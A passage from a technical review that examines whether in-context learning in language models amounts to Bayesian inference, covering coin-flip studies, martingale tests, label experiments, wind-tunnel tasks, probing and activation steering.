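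On this account, a network generalizes because it has not finished learning to memorize. Turnbull and Simon derive the sequence from the theory of kernel regression, without fitting curves to training runs. They also predict that the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random set resembles a Gaussian distribution more closely than a small one does. In one case, they trained a network with fixed random features on just four rules in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized the rules after a billion samples.

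They then tested ordinary transformers, each trained on 256 rules. The sets of rules had the same mean and covariance but differed in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. Networks trained on an ordinary random set memorized earliest. Those trained on a set with 30 per cent of the usual deviation from Gaussian kurtosis memorized later, and those trained on a set with no deviation kept generalizing.

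This result is hard to explain with Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, in which the training tasks matter only through the difference in loss and the compressed sizes of the predictors. The two adjusted sets contained equally many rules and were both symmetric, so their tables should compress to about the same size. Turnbull and Simon also report that the memorizing predictors for the different sets had similar errors on new rules. If the differences in training loss were similar too, the formula would predict memorization at about the same time for both sets. Both theories include a preference for simple solutions, which could still explain the results, but the size of a compressed program may be a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues call their measure of complexity a crucial limitation.

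In a simple setting, a theorist can calculate the complexity instead of fitting it. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) does this for text made up of topics, each with its own word frequencies. For K words and D topics, a general predictor that uses the word counts in the prompt belongs to a family with K² parameters. A specialised predictor that uses the actual topics depends on D × (K − 1) parameters. With 10 words and 1,000 topics, that is 100 parameters against 9,000. The extra loss from estimating parameters is proportional to their number divided by the number of training tokens, so the general predictor needs far less text to become accurate. This parameter count meets Cotterell's demand for independent grounding because it comes from the structure of the problem rather than from a network's behaviour.

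### Coin flips in ready-made language models

All of these networks learned from data that the researchers had generated. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) studied existing language models, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, for which nobody had specified a prior. They first measured what each model predicted without any evidence, using 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Telling the models that the coin was biased had little effect on those without instruction training, which generally still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Showing examples of flips worked better. Three examples markedly improved the forecasts, but even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

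Measuring the first forecast separately is good practice, much like asking students how long pharaohs usually reigned. But it gives only the prior's mean, not its strength. A 0.7 forecast of heads could come from a prior worth 10 imaginary coin flips or 100. Observing one tail would lower the forecast to 0.64 in the first case and only to 0.69 in the second.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from badly calibrated priors. Their other results make this hard to accept as a general diagnosis. They gave the models 100 flips from a coin whose probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. The models' forecasts did not match ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin of fixed bias, which counts all flips equally. Multiplying the earlier counts by a constant factor before adding each new flip gave a much better fit.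 This factor, fitted separately to each model, ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

With a factor of 0.31, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds about 1.4 flips for long, however many the model has seen. With 0.91, it levels off at about 11. The factor also shrinks the prior's imaginary flips, so the prior fades at the same rate. The factor for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 was 0.47, which leaves less than a thousandth of the prior's original weight after ten flips. If the fitted description is right, a bad prior can explain that model's first few forecasts but hardly any of its later ones, which deviate from ordinary updating because of the way the model discounts evidence.

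A defender could reply that discounting is sensible when a coin's bias may change, as it did in this experiment. This is a richer hypothesis, like the one used to defend the predictor that predicted 0.4 after a head, but it gives up exchangeability because the order of the flips matters. Starting from one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, with a factor of 0.5, the forecast for heads is 0.375 after a head and then a tail, but 0.625 after a tail and then a head. The hypothesis may be reasonable, but a single change in 100 flips hardly justifies a memory of one or two flips. Gupta and colleagues did not derive the factor from the experiment or from the models' training.

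Researchers could fix each model's factor before the test by estimating it from one set of sequences, then use it to predict the model's forecasts for others, including some from a coin that never changes. They could also look for the prior in the training text, which is public for Pythia and OLMoE, two of the model families in the study. There they could count how often "heads" and "tails" follow phrases like those in the prompts, and how often reported flips come in streaks.

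## Whether the account passes tests it could fail

Gupta and colleagues chose each language model's discount factor after seeing its forecasts. The critics of Bayesian psychology wanted predictions that could fail whatever prior the modeler chose, and comparisons with serious alternatives such as the two-memory heuristic. For in-context learning, one such prediction follows from exchangeability alone, so researchers can test it without knowing a model's prior.

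### The martingale property

Take the coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely at first. After one head, the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.68. Now suppose the forecaster makes up the next toss by sampling from this forecast:

- With probability 0.68 the made-up toss is a head, which raises the forecast to 0.765.
- With probability 0.32 it is a tail, which lowers the forecast to 0.5.

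The average of the new forecasts is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before. This equality is called the martingale property. Made-up tosses contain no information about the coin, so they should not move the forecast in a predictable direction.

Every Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable has this property. If order does not matter, the toss after next is as likely to be heads as the next one. The probability of heads on the toss after next is also the average of the forecasts that would follow a head or a tail on the next toss, weighted by how likely each is. That average therefore has to equal the current forecast. If a forecaster moved from 0.68 to 0.85 after a made-up head and to 0.5 after a made-up tail, the average would be 0.74, so no prior over coin biases could produce these forecasts.

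Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why the martingale property matters in practice. Halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients, a company might use a language model to simulate results for the other 50 and decide from them whether to stop the trial. Without the martingale property, the model's prediction for a patient could depend on whether that patient comes 51st or 100th, even though the order is arbitrary.

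Passing the test is weak evidence of Bayesian inference. A program that always forecasts 0.5 passes without learning anything. The discounting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted also passes, even though its forecasts depend on the order of the flips and so are not exchangeable. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a starting count of one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, its forecast moves from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25 after the first flip, and these average 0.5.

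A model that fails the test can still be Bayesian. If each toss has a 0.6 chance of differing from the last, the correct forecast for heads after a head is 0.4, but the average forecast after one made-up toss is 0.52, so correct forecasts can fail the test. The test can refute only the claim that a model makes Bayesian forecasts while assuming that order doesn't matter.

### Coins, numbers and patients

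Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used numbers drawn from a bell curve, tosses of coins with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and sentences about imaginary patients. Each patient had a disease with probability 0.7 if a symptom was present and 0.3 if it was not.

Each model saw a sample of the data and then extended it many times. The researchers checked whether the average of the generated values drifted and whether the relation between earlier and later values changed. They compared the results with the range expected from an ideal Bayesian extending the same data. The choice of prior hardly affected this range. In one coin test, replacing a uniform prior with one equivalent to 11 imaginary tosses landing on one side and one on the other changed the range by only about 0.0001.

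After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. On the numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and further tests showed that GPT-3.5's forecasts also differed from the Bayesian ones. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian range on the patient data.

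Another test measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks with more tosses. A Bayesian's spread of plausible biases roughly halves when the number of tosses quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do count against exact inference on exchangeable data, but they are less decisive about approximate inference. As the researchers themselves point out, if a model has a small probability p of going astray at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in m steps is

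1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a learner has an independent 0.01 probability of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. An approximately Bayesian learner might therefore fail on long continuations, so failures on short ones are stronger evidence against the Bayesian account.

A defender could also say that the models did not treat the data as exchangeable. People who invent random sequences tend to avoid long runs, and a model trained on their text might reasonably predict the same pattern in a list of zeros and ones. Such a model could fail the test without violating Bayes' rule. But this explanation needs evidence from the training text or from how the same model continues other lists, because otherwise it would excuse any failure.

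### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the martingale property in a more ordinary use of language models. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. Because the model receives no new information between answers, the probabilities of the options should not drift on average. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

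On a question from a common-sense benchmark, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then steadied. Kim and colleagues reduced this early drift in two ways. They added "seed" answers to the prompt, which they had obtained by asking the question separately in the usual way, and they fine-tuned the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones. They tested Llama and OLMo 3 7B on 50 questions from three benchmarks, and drift was lowest when they combined the two methods.

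These results do not overturn the earlier ones. The prompts contained no examples of a task, so the experiment tested whether a model's answers stabilize, not whether it learns from data as a Bayesian would. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The fine-tuning result shows that a network can come close to having the property, but it does not show that ordinary training produces it.

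The stable state has been described as the model's true belief, but its low accuracy makes this doubtful. On the common-sense benchmark, the option that Llama favoured over a long run of answers was correct for 50 per cent of questions, but when Llama answered only once, it was correct for 78 per cent. With five seed answers, the long-run figure returned to 78 per cent.

*Position* (2025) reports a similar early drift in networks trained on artificial data from a chosen prior. It measures the drift by the average standard deviation of the forecasts, which fell for a few steps and then levelled off. This fall is hard to interpret because the average can also fall for an ideal Bayesian, whose forecasts tend to become more certain as made-up observations accumulate.

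*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the martingale property to written reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts which way that confidence will move. If confident models usually become more confident, their reasoning is entrenching their beliefs rather than responding to evidence.

### Prompts outside the training mixture

Training hardly constrains what a network does with prompts unlike its training data, so it would be a substantive finding if its behavior on those prompts were Bayesian too.

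*A Research Question*, an undated research note, illustrates the problem with sequences made up of two symbols, A and B. In each training sequence, the probability of A is either two thirds or one third. In the test sequence, A and B are equally likely. Each A doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis, and each B halves them. If a test sequence of 100 symbols contains 55 As and 45 Bs, the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The Bayesian forecast for A is then almost 0.67, although the correct one is 0.5.

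That forecast has an expected loss of 1.085 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for the correct forecast. A learner who gave each symbol only a tenth of its usual weight as evidence would have odds of 2 to 1, a forecast of 0.56 and a loss of 1.009 bits. Statisticians call this tempered Bayesian inference. It works better here because neither hypothesis is right and it keeps substantial weight on both.

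In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on unfamiliar prompts in small-scale experiments. They found that the transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to settle on a single part of the training mixture. Tempering could account for this, but not for the transformers' ability to combine rules in new ways even when the Bayesian posterior was undefined.

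An invented example shows how a posterior can be undefined. Suppose every training sequence either counts up in digits or counts down in words. The prompt "9, 8, 7" has zero probability under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A network that continues with 6 has combined the countdown from one kind of sequence with the digits from the other. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain such behaviour. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related workshop paper, suggests that the networks learn general algorithms as well as fitting the mixture.

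The Stanford AI Lab post had already proposed extending the Bayesian account by treating a latent concept as several separate variables, such as one for syntax and another for meaning, so that Bayesian inference can handle new combinations of them. In the counting example, a prior that treats direction and format as independent gives "9, 8, 7" a positive probability. But direction and format always went together in training, so this independence would have to come from something other than the frequencies in the data, such as the network's design. The extension becomes testable if a theorist says beforehand which features a network will and won't recombine.

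On other unfamiliar prompts, networks do make the kind of mistake a Bayesian would. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) found that the posterior explained many of the ways transformers generalized beyond their training examples. When no function in the prior could have produced the data, the transformers' predictions tended to converge on wrong solutions, much as the Bayesian forecast in the two-symbol example approaches 0.67.

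Aswadi and colleagues got a less clear result in linear regression. They trained a transformer on eight rules and recovered its posterior from data the transformer generated. On familiar prompts, the recovered posterior matched that of an ideal learner that knew the eight rules. On an unfamiliar prompt, it matched neither that learner's posterior nor that of a learner that allowed any rule. The researchers could not tell whether the transformer had departed from both learners or the method had failed. The method assumes that the transformer's continuations are at least approximately exchangeable, and may fail if they aren't.

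### Wrong labels

The Stanford AI Lab post based its claims about wrong answers on *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022). They tested six language models, each with two methods of scoring the answers, and counted these as 12 models. Their prompts usually contained 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by no more than five percentage points, and by an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. In some cases, examples with only wrong labels kept more than 90 per cent of the benefit of having examples.

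Xie and colleagues had published their Bayesian theory the year before, but the post applied it to random labels only after the results were known. Its explanation, that the labels are only one clue to a familiar task, is plausible. But a large drop in accuracy would have been just as easy to explain by saying that the labels were the most informative clue.

The explanation also implies that wrong labels in the prompt can lower a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.999 that it faces a familiar two-label task, in which the usual label is right 90 per cent of the time, and a probability of 0.001 that the labels are random. If half the labels in the prompt are wrong, the probability of the familiar task is still 0.99 after four examples but only 0.22 after 16. The probability the model gives the usual label falls from 0.90 to 0.59.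 This is still above one half, so the model gives the same answer and its accuracy does not change.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found roughly this pattern in Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models. They measured the probabilities of the labels as well as accuracy, and varied the number of examples from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. Where correct labels let the models do better than guessing, random labels almost always made their forecasts worse, and the harm grew with the number of examples. The largest Llama 2 model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. The effect on accuracy was often harder to see.

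Kossen and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed much of this because it used only 16 examples, did not measure probabilities and included only one model with more than 20 billion weights. They also showed that models could learn which of two researchers had written a private message, a relation that could not have been in the training text. These findings are evidence against the view that models ignore the labels, but they are compatible with Bayesian inference.

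Consistently reversed labels are a harder test. Suppose the reversed task has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and each reversed example favours it by 9 to 1. The odds are then 0.7 to 1 after three examples and 6.6 to 1 after four. A Bayesian who considers reversal possible should therefore switch fairly suddenly and then follow the new labels. The evidence on whether language models do this is mixed:

- Kossen and colleagues found that performance typically levelled off when the labels opposed a model's existing preference. The models also relied more on examples close to the end of the prompt.
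- *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that reversed labels brought GPT-3 models down to guessing but no further, while large models went on to follow the reversed labels.
- *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models' answers matched the reversed labels 51.6 and 52.6 per cent of the time on two sets of reviews. With two possible labels, this is about what guessing would achieve.
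- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn reversed labels on tasks that required understanding the context. These included state-space models, which process text differently from transformers.

A Bayesian theorist can explain any of the label results by choosing a different set of hypotheses. A model that allows for random labels but not reversed ones would level off at chance accuracy, while one that gives reversal a reasonable prior would switch to the reversed labels. The theory could fail a test in which researchers estimated a model's prior from its response to random labels and a few reversed ones, then predicted how many more reversed labels it would need before switching. If the prior is fixed and the examples are independent, each reversed label should add about the same amount of evidence, so the model should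 not respond to the first few and then stop short of switching.

### Gradient descent and kernel regression

Some researchers think that in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a network's weights during training. In their view, the network forms a temporary rule as it processes the prompt and improves that rule in small steps that reduce its error on the prompt's examples.

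One step of gradient descent can give the same answer as Bayesian inference. Suppose the rule is y = wx, every example has x = 1, and three examples have an average y of 2. A Bayesian whose prior is centred on w = 0 and counts for as much as one example estimates w as 6/(3 + 1) = 1.5. One gradient step, starting from zero with a step size of 0.25, gives 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. But with 15 such examples, the Bayesian estimate is 30/16 = 1.88, while the same gradient step gives 7.5. A theorist can remove this difference by making the step size smaller when there are more examples, so the two accounts make different predictions only if the theorist commits to a rule for choosing the step size.

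Another rival explanation is that the network performs kernel regression. In the simplest form, it averages the outputs of the examples in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the new one. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, such an average cannot exceed 4, whereas a learner that had found the rule y = 2x would answer 6. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* reports that transformers generalised differently from a method that matches the nearest examples. That counts against simple averaging, but not against more elaborate forms of kernel regression.

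Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, compared a Bayesian account with other ways of forecasting. They gave two sizes of Qwen2.5 sequences drawn from an alphabet of four symbols. One of the alternatives predicted each symbol in proportion to how often it had appeared. After a single A, this rule gives A a probability of 1, whereas their Bayesian reference gives A 0.5 and each of the other symbols 0.17. They mixed a small uniform component into all the forecasts so that no symbol had a probability of zero.

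With one example, the smaller model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the frequency rule's by 3.3 bits. The advantage fell to 0.76 bits with four examples and 0.001 with 256, when the two forecasts are almost the same. The frequency rule is a weak rival because it treats B as impossible after a single A, which few people would do. Adding one imaginary occurrence of each symbol, called Laplace smoothing, removed nearly all the difference. Laplace smoothing is itself the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior, so this result does not refute the Bayesian account.

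In a regression task, Qwen2.5's forecasts were closer to a Bayesian forecast than to one based only on the best-fitting line. The second forecast ignores uncertainty about the line, and this uncertainty matters most when there are few examples. With four examples, the smaller model was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 1.43 bits from the other. The results suggest that the models account for some of their uncertainty, but Chlon and colleagues did not compare them with gradient descent or kernel regression.

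### When approximation becomes an excuse

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesian learners of exchangeable data. They argue that researchers should ask how much the order effects cost. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.4 when the examples come in one order and 0.6 in another. The average of its forecasts is perfect, but each separate forecast has an excess loss of 0.03 bits. In general,

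average excess loss of single orders = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single order.

After 256 symbols, the excess loss on a two-symbol task was 0.020 bits for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for the larger one. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the smaller model's loss by only about 0.003 bits. Averaging helped more when the prompts contained pieces of evidence in arbitrary order. It lowered the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

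Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin tosses, with and without information about each toss's position. The order effects disappeared without this information. Language models need position information because word order usually matters, so it is reasonable to expect some sensitivity to order even where order is irrelevant.

This reply is a sound defence of Bayesian inference as a benchmark for predictions. It does not show how a network computes them, since predictions based on simple frequencies would be almost as accurate after 256 symbols.

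Defenders can also attribute failures to a network's limited capacity, which implies that larger models should come closer to the ideal, other things being equal. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues report this trend among models without instruction training. They asked for priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations and measured how well these fitted together. But their measure is a correlation, so it could be perfect even if every update were half the correct size.

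The trend does not hold in all the evidence. On the coin tosses, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. They suggest that instruction training may be responsible. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model before and after that training.

More computation before answering can also help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models without reasoning diverged substantially from an ideal Bayesian after only a few pieces of evidence. On one of its two tasks, 20Q, modern models that reasoned before answering came very close to the ideal. But a model that writes out its reasoning may be explicitly calculating with Bayes' rule, so its success is poor evidence that models without such reasoning learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

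As in psychology, a Bayesian account can't be refuted if its defenders can excuse any mismatch as approximation. Before seeing the results, they have to specify the ideal forecast, the size of the errors and how the errors should change with the model or the prompt. For example, researchers could estimate a model's error rate from continuations of 25 coin tosses and use it to predict the model's failures over 100. They could also predict the direction of the errors. Occasional random lapses might make forecasts noisier, but a steady drift towards heads would need a different explanation.

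## Whether looking inside the network settles the question

Jones and Love argued that Bayesian models of the mind neglect the steps people go through when they think. Evidence about those steps is hard to get. Brain scans can suggest how much uncertainty someone's visual cortex represents, but nobody can change one quantity in a person's head and rerun the same thought. With a neural network, researchers can read every activation, meaning every number the network computes between prompt and forecast, then change any of them and rerun the network to see how the output changes. If a network works by Bayesian inference, they should in principle be able to find the inference inside it.

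### Tasks with an exact answer

To recognise Bayesian inference inside a network, researchers need to know the correct posterior at each step. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks for this purpose, which they called Bayesian wind tunnels. Each task has a posterior that researchers can calculate exactly and far too many hypotheses for a network to memorise.

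In one task, a secret code matches each of 20 symbols with a different output. The network receives the entries one at a time and predicts the next output. There are about 2.4 quintillion such codes, all equally likely, and every sequence uses a new one. After k entries, the Bayesian prediction gives each unused output a probability of 1/(20 − k). With four outputs left, for example, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the exact uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. A simpler network of the same size, without attention or a running memory, was off by 1.85 bits.

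This is a weak test of Bayesian inference, because a program can get the exact answer by crossing off the outputs already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest. An LSTM, an older type of network, was off by only 0.009 bits.

A harder task uses hidden Markov models, the random processes that generated Xie and colleagues' training text. The prompt begins with the model's probabilities, which are new for every sequence. An ideal learner keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after each symbol:

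new P(state) ∝ P(symbol | state) × Σ P(state | previous state) × old P(previous state)

Suppose a process is in state A with probability 0.7 and state B with probability 0.3. If A follows A with probability 0.9 and follows B with probability 0.2, the probability of A before the next symbol is seen is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If that symbol has probability 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B, the posterior probability of A is 0.69 × 0.5 / (0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.1), or about 0.92.

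Agarwal and colleagues used five states and trained a transformer on sequences of 20 symbols. Its average error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 over 30 symbols and 0.029 over 50. The error grew smoothly beyond the training length, which suggests that the transformer had learned a repeatable rule. In a separate comparison of architectures, the error was 0.41 bits for an LSTM, 0.049 for a transformer and 0.024 for Mamba, a newer type of network that keeps a running summary instead of using attention.

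Two different forecasts can be equally uncertain, so the researchers also compared the full probability distributions. On both tasks, the transformers' forecasts diverged from the exact ones by about a thousandth of a bit or less.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made the kind of rule uncertain too. In half of the sequences, the code paired up 16 symbols, so that if 3 led to 9, then 9 led to 3. The other half used an arbitrary code. After two unrelated entries, the odds of pairing are only 1.23 to 1. If the next entry reverses an earlier one, the odds rise 14-fold, because that entry is certain under pairing but has a 1 in 14 chance under an arbitrary code, which has 14 unused outputs left. The probability of pairing rises from 0.55 to 0.95.

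A small transformer's implied probability was off by an average of 0.004 when the symbols were fixed numbers and 0.003 when the researchers reshuffled them for every sequence. Crossing off used outputs could not produce this result, because the network has to adjust the probability it assigns to pairing based on the evidence.

### What the researchers found inside

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. In each layer, attention lets one position draw information from others. Every token has a key, the current position has a query, and attention gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

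In the secret-code task, Agarwal and colleagues found that the first layer's keys for different symbols pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average similarity of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. In deeper layers, the queries increasingly matched the keys of the remaining possibilities. By the end of training, the attention outputs lay along a smooth curve, ordered by how uncertain the exact posterior was. The researchers propose that the network first sets up the hypotheses, then rules some out, and finally refines its confidence.

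They also removed parts of the network. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head (a unit that matches queries to keys independently of the other heads) in the first layer mattered far more than any other. For the hidden Markov models, they trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits over 20 symbols but 1.79 bits over 50.

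Damaging these parts shows that they matter, but not what each one does. A radio goes silent without its power supply, although the power supply doesn't decode the signal. Researchers would learn more by making a controlled change and predicting the result. For example, when four outputs remain unused, they could alter the activations that mark one of the others as used, so that they mark it as unused. If those activations represent which outputs remain, the predicted probabilities should change from a quarter for each of four outputs to a fifth for each of five.

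### Examples and steering as changes of belief

Researchers can also alter activations in a language model trained on ordinary text. In activation steering, they record a layer's activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts that do and do not fit a certain personality. They subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other, then add m times the resulting direction to the layer's activations as the model answers.

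*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and others, treats examples and steering as two ways of changing a model's belief in a latent concept. Examples provide evidence, while steering changes the prior. After N examples,

log odds of the concept = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds without steering, a measures the effect of steering, and γ and α determine how quickly evidence builds up. The probability of an answer that fits the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

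As an invented example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds when √N = 6, after 36 examples. Steering with m = 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and m = −1 raises it to 64.

The formula predicts that the probability will follow an S-shaped curve as evidence accumulates, and another as steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects add up in log odds, so steering should move the point at which the model switches by a predictable amount.

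Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes-or-no questions and up to 128 examples of answers that matched one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They fitted the four numbers to the average answers at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, and predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.97. They found similar results when the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

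The additive prediction would have failed if steering had changed how much each example counted, because the curves for different steering strengths would then have differed in steepness rather than shifting sideways. But the formula is also a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and would fit any system that adds two influences and passes the sum through a gradual threshold. The results also do not show that steering changes the prior, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would add a constant to the log odds too.

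The exponent raises the same problem as the discount factors in the coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues. For exact inference from independent examples, α should be zero. If it is 0.5, 100 examples count only ten times as much as one. Bigelow and colleagues borrowed the form of this discount from earlier work and fitted its size to the answers. They also found that steering usually works in only one or a few layers and within a limited range, and that it had no clear effect on another language model, Phi-4-mini.

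### The four conditions, one by one

Bowers and Davis held that an algorithm is Bayesian only if it stores priors, computes likelihoods, multiplies the two, and does this for several hypotheses. They were writing about minds, but researchers can look for each of these features in a network.

There is little direct evidence of a stored prior. In the secret-code task, all the codes are equally likely, so the network needs no record of which ones are more common. In the pairing task, the prompt doesn't reveal that half of all sequences use pairing, so the transformer must have learned this in training. Dalal and colleagues did not find where the network holds this information, and they tested only even odds. They could train a second network on sequences in which pairing is much more common and look for internal differences. In *Belief Dynamics*, the researchers estimated b from the model's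 answers rather than reading it from the activations.

The case for likelihoods is stronger because each hidden Markov model has new probabilities, and a transformer could hardly make such accurate forecasts without using them. But the researchers did not isolate an activation that represents the likelihood of a symbol in a given state. In the secret-code task, the likelihood is whether a code fits the entries so far. The transformer may check this by attending to the remaining possibilities, although the attention keys belong to individual symbols rather than to whole codes.

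Multiplication is harder to judge because a network can multiply probabilities by adding their logarithms. The formula in *Belief Dynamics* does this, but any logistic regression does too, which makes the condition easy to meet if adding logarithms counts. Agarwal and colleagues argue that most of the numerical updating happens in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each position separately. Their evidence comes from probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from activations. These probes generally read the exact uncertainty more accurately after the feed-forward parts than before them. This shows where the information becomes easier to read, but not which calculation produces it.

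The hidden Markov models also provide the best evidence that a network can represent several hypotheses at once. An accurate forecast generally depends on the probabilities of all five states, not just the most likely one. The activations in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, according to which state was most likely, and varied within each cluster with the degree of uncertainty. Dalal and colleagues say they have not yet checked whether the transformer in the pairing task represents both kinds of rule or only recognises pairs.

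### Information that is present and information that is used

Probes and clusters show that activations contain information, but the network may not use it. Wu illustrates this with two imaginary machines. Both learn from one example whether a rule is "repeat the input" or "flip the input", and store the correct posterior. One uses the posterior to choose its output, while the other always repeats the input. A probe would find the same posterior in both, but the second machine is wrong whenever the rule is "flip".

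Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report a similar result for a real language model, Pythia-410M, in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. They found a direction in its activations that correlated with the model's uncertainty. When they removed this direction at five layers, the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's match with the Bayesian answers changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not carry it out. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, so the experiment does not rule out Bayesian inference. But it does show that a successful probe is not enough to establish that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

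Steering is better evidence that the model uses a direction, because it changes the model's answers. It shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that examples in the prompt work through it. Similarly, in another of Wu's cases, two machines both answer correctly when a researcher writes the right rule into their memory, but only one can write it there itself after seeing an example. Bigelow and colleagues assume that prompt examples do work through the direction. Researchers could test this by removing the direction while the model reads 64 examples. If the assumption is right, the examples should lose most of their effect.

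Even if a network uses an internal quantity, it may be unclear what that quantity represents. Wu imagines a learner who has only seen medicines in which the capsule's colour and its ingredients go together. The learner's predictions could depend on either, and only further cases or the learner's history can settle which. Similarly, a direction in a language model that seems to represent uncertainty might instead represent something that tends to accompany it, such as rare words. Wu accepts that the wind tunnels show that trained networks approximate posterior predictions, but argues that this agreement does not explain how a network acquired the content of the task.

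### Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian parts

In 2025 Griffiths and colleagues argued that the ability to combine familiar ideas and produce new sentences is not good evidence that the human mind works with symbols, because neural networks can do both without grammar or logic built in. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated, for example, had a structure that no sentence in its training text shared. Symbolic systems remain useful for describing the problems that minds and networks solve, while neural networks help to explain how they solve them. The argument also bears on Bayesian inference.

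Griffiths and other defenders apply the same division of labour to Bayesian models. On their view, a network can behave as Bayes' rule requires even if no part of it stores a prior or multiplies it by a likelihood. But this argument also weakens the case for theoretical Bayesians, because it implies that Bayesian behaviour is as poor a guide to a network's parts as symbolic behaviour is.

Critics have the opposite worry, that a description compatible with every circuit explains none of them. Bowers and Davis made a similar objection to the Bayesian analysis of vowel perception. The wind-tunnel results partly answer this objection, because the Bayesian description was plainly false of some networks. The description also explains, as a diagram of one circuit would not, why Transformers and Mamba make similar forecasts for hidden Markov models despite processing sequences differently. Both come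 close to the best possible forecast.

But the Bayesian description does not explain why the LSTM failed with the same objective and the same kind of data. Dalal and colleagues show this limit more clearly in another experiment. Some of their codes moved every number the same distance around a circle of 16, and a small transformer learned to recognise such codes with an error of 0.12 bits. The researchers then replaced the numbers with symbols whose order they reshuffled for each sequence, and gave the new order at the start of the prompt. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million weights also failed.

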